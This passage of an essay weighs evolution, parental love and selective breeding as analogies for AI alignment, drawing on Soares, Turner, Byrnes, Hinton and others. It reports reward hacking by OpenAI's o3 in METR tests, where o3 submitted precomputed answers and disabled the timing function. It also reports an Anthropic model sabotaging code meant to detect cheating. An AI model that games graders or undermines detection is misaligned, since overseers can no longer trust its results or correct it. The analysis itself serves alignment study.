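Soares's argument relies on the idea that strong optimization exaggerates mismatches. Alex Turner objected, in a comment on the same post, that this seems to prove too much. He imagined a copy of himself that also values coffee at $40 a month and, on reflection, is content to do so. If every small difference became serious under strong optimization, Turner and his copy would be badly misaligned as soon as either became very powerful.

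Turner is right about this case. The copy's extra want takes very little to satisfy, and he otherwise shares Turner's values, presumably including a dislike of mistreating people to get coffee. A copy who wanted as much coffee as possible would be much more alarming. So not every mismatch leads to disaster, and Soares claims only that mismatches are likely to grow.

But people's goals match fitness much less closely than the copy's match Turner's. The copy values everything Turner values and also likes coffee, while most people want hundreds of things and have no wish to spread their genes. An AI that resembled the copy would be close to a complete success, and nobody who worries about partial uptake means a case like that.

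Turner also points out that how hard values are to transmit depends on the learner. Human values look very complicated when someone tries to write them down, yet human brains acquire them all the time, so at least one kind of learner forms them easily. This is a good reply to the claim that complexity alone makes values impossible to transmit, but it doesn't show whether an AI, which learns differently and has no childhood, would form them too.

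Soares mentions another common reply, which is that living among other intelligent agents who reward trustworthiness helped make humans fair and cooperative, and may do the same for AI. He calls this wishful thinking and leaves his reasons for another occasion. One difficulty is that the pressure depends on needing the other agents. An AI that could get everything it wanted without human help would have no such reason to keep our trust, although a habit of fairness might outlast the need for it, as habits in people often do.

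### What would the AI have to care about?

The puzzle-loving AI in the illustration at least wants human welfare as humans would understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce this. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that giving an AI some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight.

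They illustrate the difference with an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and make everyone live it over and over. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could instil the other values could almost certainly prevent it. The example shows only that leaving out one value can ruin the result even if the AI gives full weight to the others.

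They think an AI is more likely to end up with wants that only loosely resemble ours. It might have something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, but these wouldn't necessarily protect us as we are. Humans who love nature would still happily remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly edit us to suit its other preferences. So a want with a weight of 0.1 doesn't simply get a tenth of the resources and keep its original meaning.

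An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could still go wrong in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, as examples rather than predictions, that it might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It might also count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

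Knowing what developers mean by a word doesn't ensure that the AI's own want has the same boundaries, so the nematode example isn't silly just because any decent language model knows that "people" doesn't mean worms. A man can know what biologists mean by fitness without it changing what he wants. The examples are most convincing for an AI that picks up a vague concern for people by accident, and less convincing if developers spend years testing that concern against awkward cases.

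Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and give each the right weight. An AI firmly motivated to do what people mean could learn the details from them. They think humanity could one day build such a system, though not with present methods or in a race. They consider it more important that an AI let people correct it after finding a mistake, and they expect this willingness to be hard to maintain as systems become more capable.

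### How a cheaper substitute can make a proxy worthless

A second invented example shows why a proxy can fail completely. Suppose an AI's only goal is to receive grateful messages from people. In training, the only way to get one is to help somebody, which uses 10 units of resources. With 1,000 units, the AI helps 100 people, receives 100 messages, and looks devoted to human welfare.

Later the AI learns to create simulated people who write equally grateful messages, using only 0.01 units per message. Its 1,000 units now produce 100,000 messages, and it helps nobody. Its wants haven't changed, and it never wanted anything that competed with gratitude.

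Diminishing returns lead an AI to divide its resources among different wants, but they don't protect anyone here, because a simulated message satisfies the same want as a real one. If the logarithmic AI had given its weight of 0.1 to grateful messages, it would still have set aside 10 of its 100 units for them, but it would have used all 10 on simulated ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts more generally that AIs will invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to fitness.

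Parents seem to resist some substitutes. A mother offered a perfectly lifelike robot in place of her son would refuse because it was a robot. She wants him, so an imitation wouldn't satisfy her. The desire for sex also used to lead to children, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having any. The difference between the correlate and component readings therefore matters for AI, because counterfeits could satisfy a want for the signs of a thriving person much more easily than a want for the actual person to thrive.

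Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate about sudden leaps in AI abilities, is less confident that human love is secure. He lists ice cream, video games, social media and virtual friends as things that appeal to our innate drives more directly than what came before. Individuals can refuse such things, as Byrnes would refuse cocaine, but he thinks whole cultures tend to drift toward them. In his view, love and friendship have mostly escaped because technology couldn't imitate other people well. He notes that Character.ai, which offers conversations with artificial characters, claimed to be handling 20,000 queries a second. If future humans could lose interest in each other this way, he argues, an AI with humanlike social instincts might lose interest in us.

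### Would an AI that loved us like a mother be safe?

Some people want to copy parental love in AI deliberately. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", with humans in the role of the baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

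Hinton thinks that attempts to keep AI permanently subservient will fail, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He expects a superintelligent system to have a strong desire to survive and gain more control, so people won't be able to rely on being in charge. Fortune reports that the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. In remarks quoted by SaskToday, he said most AI mothers would choose to keep their nurturing instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die.

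Hardly any mother would take a pill that stopped her loving her child, because she can see what would happen to the child. But people do alter some of their evolved drives. Byrnes mentions drugs that reduce hunger, drugs that improve attention, and hormonal birth control. People change a drive when it conflicts with something they care about more, so an AI could be relied on to keep its maternal instinct only if that instinct was among the things it cared about most.

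A baby's control over its mother is also limited. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't choose where the family lives. When a small girl screams at the sight of a needle, her mother has her vaccinated anyway. If the mother cared only about smiles in the next minute, she would take the girl home, but she is thinking of the girl's whole life. An AI that loved us this way would sometimes overrule us for our own good, and we might be no better than the child at telling whether it was right. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, and Hinton's proposal would need something similar for humanity.

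Parental love is usually strongest for one's own children, and selection favoured mothers who stopped giving to one child when the next would benefit more. An AI that cared for a particular group of users, or for AI systems it had helped to build, would fit this maternal pattern. Hinton needs an AI that cares for all eight billion people, who are not its offspring, without ever putting one person's interests behind another's.

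Nobody yet knows how to produce even ordinary maternal love in a machine, but one suggestion draws on the cues that trigger it. In some bird species, a mother may not feed a healthy chick if a single cue is missing. Human mothers respond to many cues, including the baby's face, smell, voice and smile, and later what the child tells them, so losing one makes little difference. Developers could likewise reward an AI for many signs of human wellbeing, hoping that the simplest motive to fit them all would be care for the people themselves.

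Using more signs should make crude failures less likely, but it can't rule out the grateful-message problem, because developers can reward only the signs they observe. The goal "whatever makes the observers record wellbeing" fits all those signs as well as "wellbeing" does. The parents of switched babies also had a full set of cues, and loved a child who wasn't their offspring. That did the child no harm, but it shows that many cues can agree and still identify the wrong target.

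Instilling a good goal may also take many attempts. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature had one small neural network that chose its actions and another that evaluated how well it was doing. The creature learned during its life from these evaluations, which were determined entirely by its genes. In the early generations, most creatures had such poor evaluation networks that learning could train them to run towards predators. Good evaluation networks appeared only after selection had removed many creatures that lacked them.

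Natural selection solves every problem by trial and error, even those an engineer could solve easily. The immense number of deaths it took to produce animals with useful motives is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to produce such motives. Some people take those deaths as a warning for AI, since humanity may not survive many failed attempts. A better reason for caution is that we see only the lineages that survived, and devoted mothers are common in them partly because the young of indifferent mothers died.

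### Developers can do things that natural selection can't

Quintin Pope thinks the human case is barely relevant to AI, partly because models can learn a concept of human values during training. He argues that developers would have to choose an obviously dangerous design to repeat evolution's results. They would have to build a system containing a second learning process whose objective doesn't include human values, give that process about a billion times more optimization than their own search used, and let it run without supervision.

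Selective breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept the breeding going carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

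*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes dogs as a somewhat reassuring case. Breeders chose which dogs reproduced and what surroundings they lived in, much as developers choose a model's training material and what to reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

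The essay also imagines a superintelligent dog, which might replace humans with better owners who never tired of playing. This would again be the problem of an easier substitute. Breeders have never had to test for it, because no dog has been able to make an owner. Dogs are good evidence that selection can produce friendliness under human supervision, but not evidence about what happens when the animal becomes more capable than the breeder.

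Gradient descent has some advantages over breeding. Breeders have to wait for a useful variation to turn up, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples. The same essay points out that a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from an ideal companion, but a language model can give a decent list of those qualities. Having the concept doesn't make the model act on it, but the essay argues that later training can connect the concept to the model's behavior. For example, models trained to help people in distress often recognize an irrational belief and gently guide the person back to reality.

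*The Selfish Machine* concludes that if foresighted people decide which AI systems survive, and they prefer docile ones, AI development resembles domestication more than life in the wild. Even fierce market competition would then not obviously favour selfish systems. This depends on people continuing to make those decisions and being able to tell docile systems from ones that only seem docile.

An AI can also fool the person or program that grades it. Natural selection has no equivalent weakness, because it depends on how many copies of a gene actually exist. In the distressed-user example, according to the breeding essay, the most common failure is that the model endorses the person's delusions instead, because developers also train it to be pleasant to talk to and it has learned what they rewarded. An AI can thus learn the wrong lesson during training itself, whereas parents stopped tracking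 fitness after their surroundings changed.

### What if the designer leaves the room?

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, but he replaces the evolution analogy with a story he finds more worrying. In the story, a minor goddess called Ev designs human beings. She wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible innate drives, such as disliking pain and liking sweet food. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, fixes the faults, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

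When Ev returns, people are consulting horoscopes, playing video games and taking hormones to avoid having children. Byrnes claims only that she would be surprised, not that she would be disappointed, since she is fictional and readers can give her whatever final goal they like. Surprise is enough to worry a programmer because some surprises are unpleasant. This claim usefully avoids the argument about whether natural selection had a target at all.

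Her tests failed because people later invented options that didn't exist when she ran them, and she couldn't have seen beforehand how they would feel about those options. Byrnes expects the same problem with any AI that can keep generating ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them. He therefore doubts that testing before release can give high confidence in how such an AI will behave. He says that after a lifetime of watching people he is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do.

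He takes supervision during use more seriously, because developers don't have to leave a system unwatched, as Ev left humans during 100,000 years on Mount Olympus. They can check on it every day, look inside it while it runs, and retrain it when it does something they dislike. In Ev's place, they might have noticed when humans began using condoms and changed human drives in response.

People who are more optimistic than Byrnes add that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes gives the example of an engineered plague, which he has no idea how to make but firmly opposes. An AI could similarly learn human preferences about things that neither it nor its developers can do yet, and ask when it is unsure. If it firmly wants to be helpful, gaining new abilities need not change that.

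Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that "reality hits back" at false beliefs in a way that it doesn't at bad goals. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will see its experiments fail, but one that wants grateful messages instead of grateful people will see all its plans succeed, and only its supervisors can correct it. Much depends on whether they keep enough control to do that. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. Companies have an incentive to let a capable system work with less checking, since checking takes time, and the most useful work may be the hardest to check.

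### Have trained models learned the goal or the grader?

Researchers can now examine some of these predictions directly in recent models. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often models cheated in its tests on two sets of tasks, one of demanding AI research problems and the other of a much wider range of software work. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at the research problems (about 30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at the software tasks (0.7%).

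In one task, METR asked for a faster version of a piece of code. o3 instead found the correct answer the scoring program had already worked out, submitted it, and disabled the function the program needed to time it properly. METR thought the two rates might differ so much because o3 could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks. When METR showed o3 what it had done in such a case and asked whether the user had intended this, it said no ten times out of ten.

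This counts against the hope that a model will adopt a goal once it understands it. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but o3 could evidently recognize what the user wanted. In that respect it was like a modern man who understands fitness and uses a condom anyway. The comparison with parents doesn't extend to the cheating, because a man can't increase his fitness by tampering with a record of how many children he has. AI training uses a separate score that the AI can aim at, and human evolution had no counterpart to it.

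The results don't prove that o3 wanted a high score. It may have been an adaptation-executer too, trying whatever tended to raise scores in training out of habit, with no general aim. Such a habit might be easier to remove than an aim. Cheating also wasn't o3's normal behaviour, since it cheated in fewer than one in a hundred attempts across the wider set of tasks.

In an experiment published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, which the training rewarded, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

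Parents offer no close parallel to this. Parents who use contraception usually go on loving the children they already have, and don't become cruel to them. The breeding essay notes that people's personalities and values don't typically change so much in response to recent rewards. An AI that has taken on part of its developers' goal may hold that part less securely than parents hold their love for their children, because training aimed at something else can disturb it.

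The Anthropic researchers also found a remedy that natural selection could never have used. They repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently it had learned something like "I am the kind of system that breaks rules" from the original training, and the instruction let it learn a narrower lesson from the same rewards.
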